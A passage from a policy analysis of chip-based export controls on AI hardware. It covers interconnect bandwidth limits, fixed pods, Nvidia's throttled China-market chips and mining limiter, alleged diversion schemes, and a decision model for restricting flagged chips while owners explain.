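The last option is to block particular functions. Chris Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, points out that modern chips already report their calculations, temperature and power use in real time. He thinks designers could in principle repurpose these interfaces to restrict some capabilities unless the owner has the right licence. But it is hard to find a function that only the unwanted work needs. Training a model and running one rely on much the same arithmetic, so blocking that arithmetic would stop both.

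### What slow links do to training

One simple way to train a model on many chips is to give each chip a copy of the model and its own share of the data. At each step, every chip computes a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The chips must combine their gradients before the next step. For a model with 7 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per parameter, each gradient is 14 GB.

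A common way to combine them is a ring exchange. Each of *N* chips divides its gradient into *N* pieces and passes pieces to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes them on. After *N* − 1 passes, each chip holds the finished total for one piece. Another *N* − 1 passes carry the finished pieces to every chip. Each chip therefore sends

2 × 14 × (*N* − 1) ÷ *N* gigabytes.

Each chip has to send 24.5 GB per step when eight chips train together, and almost 28 GB when a thousand do. Sending 28 GB takes 0.07 s at 400 GB/s and 28 s at 1 GB/s. If the computation takes 1 s and the chips do no other work during the exchange, the lower speed lengthens each step from 1.07 s to 29 s. Training becomes about 27 times slower, so a one-month run takes more than two years.

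Engineers can reduce the waiting by starting to send the first parts of the gradient while the chip is still computing the rest. At best, a step then takes only as long as the slower of the two activities:

| Sending rate per chip | Time for the exchange | Step without overlap | Step with perfect overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 GB/s | 0.07 s | 1.07 s | 1 s |
| 50 GB/s | 0.56 s | 1.56 s | 1 s |
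| 10 GB/s | 2.8 s | 3.8 s | 2.8 s |
| 1 GB/s | 28 s | 29 s | 28 s |

In this example, a skilled team can overlap the whole exchange with computation as long as each chip can send at least 28 GB/s. A mild limit might therefore slow such a team by almost nothing, but at 1 GB/s the overlap barely helps.

A single H100 can run the finished model without contacting another chip, because the model takes up 14 GB and the H100 has 80 GB of memory. The queries and answers are only kilobytes of text, so even if the 1 GB/s limit covered the connection to the server's processor, the main effect would be that the model took 14 s to load.

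A bandwidth limit would affect larger models more. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so it needs more than ten H100s once working memory is included. Those chips have to exchange intermediate results for every word they produce, so a bandwidth limit would slow them down unless it exempted the links between them.

### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

A fixed set, in which chips communicate at high speed only with a predetermined group of chips, preserves those links. The idea comes from the 2023 RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, which describes two technical features that could justify exempting a chip from export controls: offline licensing and the fixed set.

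In a fixed set, the supplier authorises a group of chips, called a pod, to work together. Links inside the pod run at full speed, but links to anything outside it are very slow. A customer could run models on the pod or train modest ones. A smuggler who collected fifty pods would have fifty small clusters and would struggle to combine them into a large one. Ansari notes that the H100 already has the fast links a pod needs, but nobody has built the restriction on outside traffic. Ansari traces one figure for that restriction, less than 1 GB/s, to a BIS request for public comment.

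Whether that figure would be low enough depends on the size of the pod and on whether the limit applies to each chip or to the whole pod. Suppose pods of 256 chips are training the 7-billion-parameter model. The chips in each pod first combine their gradients over the fast links, so each chip holds the pod's total for 1/256 of the gradient. Each chip then exchanges only that share with its counterparts in other pods, sending about 0.11 GB instead of 28 GB. If every chip has its own 1 GB/s outside connection, this takes 0.11 s, and training is only about 10% slower than with no limit. With pods of eight, each chip sends 3.5 GB outside the pod, and training is about four times slower. If all 256 chips shared a single 1 GB/s connection, the exchange would again take 28 s. A rule would therefore have to limit the pod's total outside traffic or keep pods small. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, which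 Kulp co-wrote, leaves the pod's size and its outside bandwidth as open questions.

Pods also need a way to replace broken chips. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 0.45% a year, a pod of 256 would need about one new chip annually. The pod must accept the replacement without also letting a smuggler add chips, and nobody has settled how to do this securely. The paper also calls for chips to disable themselves if they detect altered firmware or an unauthorised addition to the pod, so a partial limit may need a full shutdown as a backup.

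Its alternative is an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect or how much bandwidth they may use. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip that tries to exchange data with it. A trusted body, such as a regulator, sets the cap. The chips check it periodically and reduce or stop their communication if it has been lowered. An adjustable cap suits an uncertain location better than a fixed set does, because the trusted body can change the limit after the sale.

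Designers also have to decide which equipment enforces the limit. Data-centre management software already shows which chips are connected, but an uncooperative owner might tamper with it. Network switches detect only the devices connected directly to them, and data centres use equipment from many suppliers. A stronger method would encrypt everything a chip sends to other chips and give the decryption keys only to an approved group. The H100 already has encryption circuits for its PCIe traffic, but a future chip would probably need similar circuits for NVLink.

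A cheaper approach uses the H100's existing counters for calculations, memory access and traffic over both kinds of link. The RAND paper suggests that extra logic could keep the measured activity below a maximum set in a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined adversary, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari rates limits on cluster size as near-term if outside infrastructure enforces them and speculative if the chip does.

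### Built in at sale or switched on later

A limit that the maker builds in before sale needs no location check. It applies to every chip of that model, wherever the chip is, and the buyer can plan around it. However, lawful customers also get a slower product.

A limit that switches on only after a failed check doesn't affect lawful owners while their chips pass, but it is harder to build. As with shutdown, the design is more dependable if a chip loses its fast links when its permission for them expires. An attacker may also try to raise the limit by sending a false instruction. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* treats it as an open question whether bandwidth limits can be remotely adjustable after manufacture without being easy for a moderately well-funded attacker to bypass.

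Kulp and colleagues proposed the bandwidth limit as a built-in feature, while Brass and Aarne had in mind one that follows a doubtful check.

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a chapter of the 2025 *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, Tao Burga drafted changes to an exception that let companies in many countries each import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without an export licence. His draft would cut the limit to 200 in places with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certificate.

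To earn the certificate, a chip would need at least one of two features. It could let the exporter and BIS check regularly, for example every month, that it had not moved to a prohibited destination. Or it could become much less useful for activities such as training dual-use AI models, especially after such a move. Burga gives the examples of revoking the chip's operating licence and restricting its interconnect bandwidth, and also mentions selling chips in fixed sets. The features would have to be hard to tamper with, or show clear signs of tampering. Location checks could count towards certification 60 days after the rule's publication, and throttling after ten months.

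One feature would be enough to qualify, so a chipmaker could build location checks and no throttle. The draft also calls for checks that focus on avoiding false negatives, where a chip in a prohibited place appears to be somewhere permitted. That is sensible for choosing which chips to investigate, but it usually means more false alarms. If the same checks triggered the throttle, they would slow more lawful chips.

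Burga does not think such features would make it safe to sell chips to China or Russia, because a state could find ways around them. Diverted chips often end up in China, so the same attackers would be trying to bypass their limits. He responds that certified chips would at worst be as restricted as chips already were under the exception. But in May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the January 2025 rule that had created the exception.

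### The slower chips Nvidia made for China

The United States has already tried a bandwidth threshold, and Nvidia responded by building slower links into its chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new category of controlled chips. It covered chips with a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions and excluding traffic to memory, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). A chip was covered only if it also exceeded a threshold for computing performance, so Nvidia could take a fast chip out of the category by slowing its links.

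It did so twice. The A800 was an A100 with its NVLink rate cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was an H100 with the rate cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800 computed about as fast as the H100 in the number formats that AI uses. (It lost most of its high-precision arithmetic, which matters for physics simulations and very little for AI, so it is also an example of a limit on particular functions.)

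These link speeds count both directions, so an H100 can send about 450 GB/s and an H800 about 200 GB/s. In the training example, the exchange would take 0.06 s on H100s and 0.14 s on H800s, so each step would take about 7% longer on H800s. The difference could disappear if the exchange overlaps well with computation. The cut affected only the links between chips in a server, usually eight of them, and not the network between servers.

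The Chinese company DeepSeek then showed what a capable team could do with these chips. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on H800s, which had been unrestricted until October 2023. R1's release surprised investors so much that the Nasdaq fell 3.1% in a day. DeepSeek developed R1 from V3, which it trained on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report on V3. Its engineers overlapped communication with computation and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication. This used about 15% of the units, a noticeable share, although a team using H100s would also have to devote some capacity to communication.

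The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the threshold well before R1 appeared. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the earlier criteria in October 2023, and the National Law Review reported that it no longer used interconnect bandwidth to identify restricted chips. In a passage quoted by Export Compliance Daily, BIS explained that some chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The new rule used computing performance and performance density, which is computing performance relative to chip area. An official said the density measure was meant to stop companies from combining smaller chips to reach similar performance.

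Nvidia next took the opposite approach with the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's peak computing rate for AI but fast links and memory. This makes it well suited to inference, or running finished models. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says that Tencent nevertheless installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, probably in breach of separate US limits on supercomputers. Chips designed mainly for inference can still contribute to training if their owner has enough of them.

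Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers exports to China case by case for chips below set levels of computing performance and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory. Memory bandwidth matters for inference because a chip that serves one user at a time has to read the whole model for roughly every word it writes. Reading the 14 GB model takes about 4 ms on an H100, but would take 140 ms if the chip's memory ran at only 100 GB/s. A throttle on memory would therefore slow inference on a single chip, which a throttle on links cannot do.

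None of these cases tested a limit that switches on after a failed location check. Nvidia's limits were permanent and known in advance, so DeepSeek could design its software for them. The 2022 rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" faster links, so a limit that software could lift would not have exempted a chip. A location-triggered limit has to be adjustable, and it could suddenly slow a cluster whose owner had built it for fast links. It could also be much stricter. For example, a limit of 1 GB/s is about 1/200 of what an H800 can send. The H800 is good evidence that cutting link speed by about half does little to stop training, but we can't tell from it how well DeepSeek would have managed at 1 GB/s.

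### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has also slowed its own products when it detected unwanted use. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Nvidia wrote driver software for the new RTX 3060 that detected Ethereum's mining calculations and cut the mining rate by about half, without slowing games. Nvidia said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent people from removing the limit. It later extended the limit to other cards.

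The limit first failed in March 2021, within weeks of the launch, when Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed it from the RTX 3060. Miners then found ways to recover part of the lost speed on later cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of them. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which left the limit with little purpose.

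Like Petrie's offline licensing, a location-triggered limit would not have to detect what work the chip is doing, but it would be harder to secure in other ways. A miner who beat Nvidia's limit earned some extra income from a card he already owned lawfully, whereas someone who beats an export control may gain the use of thousands of restricted chips and may have a government's help. Rohlf warns that if every chip shares the same software flaw, an attacker who finds it once can use it on all of them. He thinks the resources needed to defeat a control should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. Nvidia's limit did not meet that standard, because one download of the NiceHash software worked on card after card.

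The mining limit shows that a chipmaker can ship a selective throttle on a mass-market product when it has a commercial reason to. It is weak evidence that such a throttle would keep working for years against an owner who is trying to disable it.

### Does slowing large clusters achieve enough?

The main objection to bandwidth limits is that they leave too much possible. A smuggled chip with slow links can still run a model for surveillance or military planning, which are among the uses the controls were meant to hinder. Inference is also becoming a larger part of what makes AI systems capable. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers can improve a system's results by using more computation when it answers instead of when it trains. Many buyers also have too few chips for the limit to matter much. The institutional purchases that Tom's Hardware described totaled 56 chips,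 enough to run many small models separately.

Training with infrequent communication is a more direct threat because it weakens the limit on the one task the limit is meant to stop. In the example, suppose the chips train separately for 100 steps between exchanges. At 1 GB/s, each exchange takes 28 s, which adds an average of only 0.28 s per step. Each step then takes 1.28 s, about 20% longer than with fast links and an exchange after every step, whereas the original limit made it 27 times longer. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the method may need more computation to reach the same quality. But even with a large loss of efficiency, it would be far better than waiting 28 s after every step.

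Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters with chips on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds, and cites a warning from Ramiah and colleagues that such progress makes the long-term value of networking limits increasingly questionable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes another weakness, which is that an attacker who compromised a few devices could use them as bridges to carry combined gradients between pods, without breaking the limit on every chip. According to the same paper, decentralised training is likely to cause less trouble for location checks and operating licences, which don't depend on how chips exchange data.

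Supporters of bandwidth limits can reply that a limit can be useful without stopping training. Ten billion parameters is small compared with leading models, and the methods would have to work at much larger scales to undermine the controls. Until they do, an organisation with thousands of diverted chips would have to accept slower training, do extra engineering or look for unrestricted hardware. Any of these could delay a frontier model by months. If a false alarm triggered the same limit for a lawful owner, they would lose little as long as their work fit on one chip or inside one pod.

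This reply is reasonable for a limit as strict as 1 GB/s per chip or per pod, but much weaker for one like the H800's. It also depends on how quickly low-communication training improves, which a chip designer has to guess years before the chip is in use. Ansari found no quantitative study of which bandwidth thresholds would prevent frontier training and still permit legitimate high-performance computing. Without one, a regulator who wants to be sure of slowing a large cluster would also have to reduce the chips' compute rate, which would slow the hospital's scans.

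## Restrictions that last until the owner explains

The harm such a limit does to the hospital depends partly on how long it lasts. A provisional restriction is a shutdown or partial limit that stays in place until the owner gives a satisfactory explanation. Even a strict limit causes little harm if the owner can do that in an afternoon, but a mild one could last for months if nobody has decided what counts as an explanation or who should judge it.

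### What the proposals specify

The idea comes from Brass and Aarne, whose partial region lock would apply "pending further clarification from the chip owner that they are engaging in legitimate activity". They don't say how the clarification would work. They also leave open who would verify locations (they suggest the chipmakers or BIS) and what oversight would prevent misuse.

A slow reply makes a chip's location uncertain, but their wording requires the owner to show that its activity is legitimate, which location alone can't prove. A procedure therefore has to specify whether proof of location is enough to end the restriction. It probably should be, since otherwise a change of internet provider could expose a company's whole business to investigation.

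An unsigned memo that builds on their study and draws on interviews with seven academics gives more detail on what should happen before anyone restricts a chip. Each landmark would time several replies, typically 20, and keep the shortest time. The system would compare results over hours or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious readings persisted. Staff could then trace the network path and consult the internet provider. The memo allows for slowing or deactivating chips after failed checks, but only once someone has thoroughly validated the system. It doesn't explain how an owner could contest a flag or get a restricted chip back to full speed.

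Avellar and Grunewald describe the investigation in the most detail. They would leave any penalty to ordinary enforcement once investigators confirm a violation, and they don't propose restricting the chip in the meantime.

Together, these works leave much of the procedure undecided:

| Decision | What someone has to settle | What the three works offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | How many bad readings, over what period | A consistent pattern over hours or days, with no number |
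| Notice | Whom to tell, and how much to disclose | General notice that chips must answer landmarks, but none about a particular doubt |
| Grace period | How long the chip runs normally after notice | Nothing |
| Restriction | What the chip loses | Less interconnect bandwidth, as an example, or throttling or deactivation |
| Evidence | What is enough to end the doubt | Methods for investigators, but no standard for the owner to meet |
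| Decision-maker | Who judges the evidence | Open; BIS or accredited auditors could carry out inspections |
| Deadline | How long the owner and the regulator each have | 24 to 48 hours, as an example, for returning selected chips |
| Appeal | Who reviews a refusal | Nothing |
| Release | What restores full function, and for how long | Clarification that the activity is legitimate |
| Escalation | What follows a poor answer or none | Further investigation, then enforcement |

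Giving early notice is a fairly easy choice, because a lawful owner needs it to respond. It also gives a smuggler time to prepare a story, but he would find out anyway once his chips slowed down. Operating licences could supply the grace period, because chips that renew early, as in the earlier example, have between five and seven days left when the authoriser stops renewing. The case for a grace period is weaker when a fast reply has placed a chip outside its licensed country, because a network fault can't explain that reading.

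Setting a deadline for the regulator is harder. Suppose BIS can decide 50 cases a month and receives 80. After six months it has a backlog of 180 cases, and an owner who sends complete evidence on the first day waits more than three months for an answer. One remedy is to lift the restriction automatically if BIS hasn't ruled within, say, ten days of receiving complete evidence, and let the chip run at full speed while the investigation continues. Some smugglers would benefit from this rule, but without it, lawful owners' chips would stay restricted because the agency has too few staff.

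### What the owner can offer as evidence

Another location check is the easiest evidence to get. If congestion caused the slow reply, a check an hour later may resolve the uncertainty before anyone contacts the owner. But if the internet provider has permanently changed the route, more checks will give the same wide circle.

Frequent checks can also help show that a chip hasn't been smuggled. A smuggler has to switch a chip off to ship it, and a flight from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen takes about four hours. If a chip responds every hour before and after its replies slow down, it can't have made the trip, assuming it was in Malaysia to begin with and nobody has extracted its key. Daily checks leave enough time for the flight, so they can't rule it out.

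An owner can use documents to explain why a reading changed. A dated contract with a new internet provider, confirmed by the provider, would account for a jump in delay on that date, but it wouldn't show where the chips are. Avellar and Grunewald describe document checks that trace chips from the manufacturer to the data centre through invoices, air waybills and warehouse receipts. They expect this method to work only against people of low to moderate sophistication, because companies can forge papers and hide behind complicated ownership.

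In a directed video walkthrough, employees carry a camera through the data centre while an auditor tells them where to go, which rack to open and what code to hold up. The unpredictable instructions make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated scene, but the auditor still sees mostly casings and stickers.

An on-site inspector can handle the equipment, confirm that it works and look for signs that someone has moved the labels. To do this well, the inspector needs a list of the chips that should be there. BIS's export filings and licence applications record what a company has received over time, not what is in the building today. According to Avellar and Grunewald, existing record-keeping rules require inventory logs only from data centres in a BIS pre-approval programme.

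One proposal is to screen chips by serial number and then ask a powered-on chip for attestation. An inspector could also bring a portable landmark, so that a server in China could not respond in place of a rack in Kuala Lumpur. The inspector could then test every running chip in the building without removing any.

Under random return requests, BIS would pick chips from a central registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a US embassy or trade office. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, on a par with on-site inspection. However, an owner whose chips were in Shenzhen could still meet the deadline, because a courier could fly a few of them to Kuala Lumpur within a day. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore require an established carrier such as DHL, whose records should help to show where it collected the parcel. Embassy staff would also have to watch for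 replicas and for serial numbers moved from one chip to another, and a signed challenge would be a better test than the sticker.

The number of chips matters too. If a fraction *f* of a large fleet has gone and BIS picks *n* chips at random, the chance that at least one of them is missing is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share of fleet diverted | 10 chips requested | 30 chips requested | 100 chips requested |
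| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A modest request will therefore usually reveal that a large part of a fleet is missing, but it can easily miss a few stolen chips. Avellar and Grunewald argue that random requests would add little to the number of chips that data centres already replace. That is reasonable for occasional audits, but it understates the burden when the aim is to settle a doubt quickly. At the 0.45% annual rate given earlier, asking for 30 chips from a fleet of 2,000 means removing more than three years' worth of replacements in two days. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS lend the owner chips from a reserve stock. They also propose starting the scheme in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

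### An explanation can be staged

Prosecutors allege that the replica servers in the Super Micro indictment were part of a much larger scheme. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The defendants and the company's executives allegedly prepared false records to get the orders approved, and the company allegedly sent servers on to China in unmarked boxes. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth left between late April and mid-May 2025.

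The manufacturer audited the company that August. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of replicas in all, and set some out in a rented warehouse for the audit. They allegedly reused some of those for a Commerce Department inspection, which Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. According to the Justice Department, surveillance cameras recorded one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and another broker preparing the replicas. The two allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald note that the indictment also alleges that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

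These claims come from an indictment and have not been tested at trial. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and Fortune (2026) reports that the court has moved his trial to March 2027. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 9 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, but his plea does not prove the charges against Liaw or Chang. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

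If the allegations are true, a warehouse was a clever choice, because servers in storage are switched off and an owner can truthfully say that even lawful ones won't answer a location check. A regulator who accepted that explanation, along with purchase records and a look at the unopened boxes, might have lifted a restriction on chips that were already in China. It would have been much harder to satisfy an inspector who picked ten boxes at random, had the servers unpacked and powered on, and tested whether their chips could sign a fresh challenge. Even if half the servers had been genuine, ten picks would almost certainly have included a replica.

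### The Unverified List

BIS already restricts foreign companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm. It places them on its Unverified List, typically because it could not complete an end-use check, which is an inspection of who has received American goods and how they are using them. A company can be on the list without having broken any rule.

A listed company can still buy American goods, but exporters can't use licence exceptions to supply it. They must also get a signed statement from the company before any shipment that needs no licence, and they must file electronic export information for every physical export covered by the rules, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS removes a company from the list once it has verified that the company is legitimate. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, a legal briefing, mentions 27 such removals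 in one round.

In October 2022 BIS set a timetable for when a foreign government delays a check. If the check is not complete within 60 days of the request, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* (2022). The Entity List is much stricter, because exporters generally need a licence to supply the companies on it and BIS often refuses to grant one.

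BIS added 31 Chinese companies to the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy, including the memory-chip maker YMTC. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, said the aim was to prevent diversion where a government blocked timely checks, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). A former Commerce official told the same publication that China's commerce ministry had sometimes allowed inspectors only half a day. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the restrictions escalate whether the company or its government is at fault. A lawful chip owner could similarly face restrictions because a network operator it doesn't control changed a route.

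The Unverified List is part of the export regulations, but the 60-day timetable comes from a policy memorandum, which BIS can change more easily. In October 2024, BIS was still removing companies from the list after successful checks, but that doesn't establish that it still follows the timetable in December 2026.

The list is only a partial model for chips. Listing mainly affects what a company can buy next, whereas a chip restriction affects equipment the company already owns and may be using. Steps of 60 days would be far too long for a lawful owner whose chips had been slowed, and would give a smuggler whose chips had not been slowed more time to use them at full speed. A smuggler can also abandon a listed shell company and set up another, while a restriction stays with the chip. But the restriction may affect people outside the dispute, such as a hospital that rents computing time from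 the owner. BIS publishes its list, so a company knows it has a problem, but the owner of a restricted chip might at first notice only that the machine was slow.

### A lawful data centre after a network change

The following timeline is an illustration with invented deadlines. A data centre near Kuala Lumpur has 2,000 controlled chips. Each chip responds to a landmark server in Singapore once a day, normally in 5 ms. The owner then switches to a cheaper internet provider.

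| Day | What happens | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The new provider sends traffic by a longer route. Replies now take 40 ms, so the chips could be in Malaysia or China. | Full speed |
| 2 | Repeated checks give the same result. The regulator emails and telephones the owner, lists the chips and the measurements, and allows five days for an explanation. | Full speed |
| 5 | The owner sends the new contract and a letter from the provider. The regulator accepts that these explain the delay, but asks for 30 randomly chosen chips within 48 hours. | Full speed |
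| 7 | The deadline passes with 22 of the 30 chips at the US embassy. The regulator cuts the bandwidth between the data centre's servers. | Limited |
| 8 | The other eight chips arrive. All 30 sign fresh challenges, and the carrier's records show that it collected them at the data centre on day 6. | Limited |
| 9 | The regulator lifts the limit. It will accept slow readings from this site for 30 days while it installs a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. | Full speed |
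| 25 | The new landmark receives replies within 1 ms, and the regulator closes the case. | Full speed |

The limit lasts two days, or 4,000 chip-days across the data centre. If the regulator had imposed it at the first slow reading and nothing else had changed, it would have lasted nine days, or 18,000 chip-days. A two-day extension on day 7 would have avoided the limit, and the owner's cooperation by then was a good reason to grant one. Hourly checks might have resolved the doubt about the chips' location on day 0, because the chips would have kept responding throughout the change of provider.

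The release includes the new landmark because, without it, the next day's check would also take 40 ms and the procedure would start again. An owner who has just passed an inspection could use the 30 days of tolerance to move the chips. The regulator could reduce this risk by checking every hour during that period and treating a gap of several hours as a new alert.

An owner who never answers gets the same notice on day 2 and the same limit on day 7. The regulator should then try to reach the owner through the exporter and the distributor, in case the first notice went to a former employee or the company has sold the chips. The unsigned memo would require owners to report resales and decommissioning, which should make such mix-ups less common. If the owner still hasn't answered by day 14, the authoriser stops renewing the operating licences, and the chips stop by day 21. BIS could also delay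 further exports to the same buyer.

Silence doesn't prove diversion, because the owner may be bankrupt or disorganised. A late answer with good evidence should still lead to release. But a shutdown is easier to justify for an owner who has ignored several notices than for one who has sent 30 chips to an embassy. If the silent owner has disabled the lock, or never installed the firmware that contains it, the chips will keep running at full speed past day 21, and only the investigation and the hold on new exports will have any effect.

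## Weighing wrongful shutdown against continued illicit use

In the Kuala Lumpur example, the regulator limited 2,000 lawful chips because eight of the 30 it had asked for were late. Leaving them alone would have been better, but the regulator couldn't know that on day 7. If the owner had been a smuggler, each extra day at full speed would have helped illicit users. How sure a regulator should be before it acts depends on how much harm a diverted chip does, how much a lawful owner loses, and how much a partial limit affects each.

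### A small decision model

The following model is an original illustration with invented numbers. It uses three quantities:

- *p* is the probability of diversion.
- *H* is the harm that a diverted chip does in a day of normal running.
- *C* is the cost of stopping a lawful chip for a day.

A partial limit prevents a share *a* of the harm if the chip is diverted, and imposes a share *b* of the losses from a full shutdown if the chip is lawful.

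| Response | Expected loss per day |
| --- | --- |
| Leave the chip running | *pH* |
| Partial limit | *p*(1 − *a*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*bC* |
| Full shutdown | (1 − *p*)*C* |

A limit is better than no action when the harm it prevents, *paH*, is greater than the cost it imposes, (1 − *p*)*bC*. Dividing both by (1 − *p*)*aH* gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) > (*b*/*a*) × (*C*/*H*).

The left-hand side is the odds of diversion. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 75% means odds of 3.

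Moving from a limit to a shutdown prevents a further *p*(1 − *a*)*H* of harm and costs a further (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*C*. Shutdown is therefore better than a limit when

*p*/(1 − *p*) > ((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) × (*C*/*H*).

A limit can be the best choice only if the first threshold is lower than the second, which requires *b*/*a* < (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). Multiplying both sides by *a*(1 − *a*) gives *b* − *ab* < *a* − *ab*, or *b* < *a*. The share of the harm that the limit removes must therefore be larger than the share of the cost that it imposes. If it isn't, the regulator should choose between no action and shutdown, switching to shutdown when the odds exceed *C*/*H*.

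Suppose a limit removes 60% of the harm and imposes 30% of the cost:

| Harm compared with cost | Limit from | Shut down from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *H* = *C*/5 | 71% | 90% |
| *H* = *C* | 33% | 64% |
| *H* = 5*C* | 9% | 26% |

Slowing a chip's clock is never clearly the best choice in this model, because it reduces lawful and illicit work by about the same proportion, making *a* and *b* roughly equal. A bandwidth limit does better if diverted chips are training large models and lawful ones are running small models. With *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1 and *H* = *C*, a bandwidth limit would be the best response for any probability between 10% and 90%. But a lawful company that trains a model on 2,000 chips would lose as much speed as a smuggler doing the same thing, so the regulator needs to know something about the owner's work before assuming that *b* is low.

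### How likely diversion is after a flag

Next, the regulator has to estimate *p*. Suppose 1% of 100,000 exported chips are diverted, and a location check flags 95% of the diverted chips and 1% of the lawful ones.

| | All chips | Flagged once | Flagged twice, if errors are independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diverted | 1,000 | 950 | About 903 |
| Lawful | 99,000 | 990 | About 10 |
| Share diverted | 1% | 49% | 99% |

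The check rarely flags a lawful chip, but there are 99 times as many lawful chips as diverted ones. A regulator that shut down each chip the first time it was flagged would therefore stop slightly more lawful chips than diverted ones.

With *H* = *C*, a probability of 49% falls between the two thresholds, so a limit is best. Across all 1,940 flagged chips, the daily loss is 950*C* with no action, 677*C* with a limit and 990*C* with a shutdown. With *H* = 5*C*, the daily loss is 4,750*C* with no action, 2,197*C* with a limit and 990*C* with a shutdown, so a shutdown is best.

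These results depend heavily on the share of chips that smugglers have diverted. If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, a flagged chip has only a 9% chance of being diverted. If it is 10%, the chance is 91%. Nobody knows the true share, and it probably varies by region. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, US authorities believe that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips have reached Chinese buyers through third parties, and Southeast Asia has become an important transit point. A slow reply from a chip in Malaysia should therefore be more worrying than the same reply from a chip in Norway.

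The share also depends on which chips the checks cover. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about the size of the fleet in the example. But most of its users joined voluntarily, and smugglers are unlikely to do so, so diverted chips are probably rarer in that group than among exported chips as a whole.

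A test on ordinary computers gives some idea of realistic error rates. In *CPV*, Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot describe a method that uses signal delays to judge whether a computer is inside a triangle formed by three servers around its claimed location. In April 2013, they tested it on 146 honest claims and 2,301 false ones, using 80 machines in the United States and Canada. The method rejected 12.3% of the honest claims and accepted 9% of the false ones. When they left out honest machines close to the triangles' edges, the false rejection rate fell to about 2% and the false acceptance rate to about 1%.

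If 1% of chips are diverted, a flagged chip has a 33% chance of being diverted under the better pair of error rates, but only 7% under the worse pair. The true error rates may be higher, because the researchers chose the best settings for each triangle using the same measurements they used to test the method. False claims are easier to detect over long distances. The method rejected 97% of false claims from machines more than 200 km from their claimed locations, and Shenzhen is much farther than that from Kuala Lumpur.

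A very strict rule can flag so many lawful chips that a flag is almost no evidence of diversion. Brass and Aarne thought half of lawful chips might fail with the full-speed-of-light bound. If 1% of chips have been diverted and every diverted chip also fails, a chip that fails has only about a 2% chance of having been diverted.

### Why a second flag may add little

The 99% figure after two flags assumes that a lawful chip's errors are independent, which is roughly true when brief congestion causes them. In the *CPV* experiment, repeated measurements reduced the errors at first, but away from the edges the rates levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds. Three machines with exceptionally high, unexplained delays were very hard to distinguish from machines making false claims, and more measurements would probably have given the same result.

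The unsigned memo on location checks warns that internet providers in places with less developed networks may send domestic traffic through other countries. A lawful chip that fails a location check for this reason will keep failing as long as its traffic is routed this way.

Suppose that some of the 990 false alarms persist and the rest are independent from one check to the next:

| Share of false alarms that persist | Chance of diversion after two flags |
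| --- | --- |
| None | 99% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 64% |
| All | 48% |

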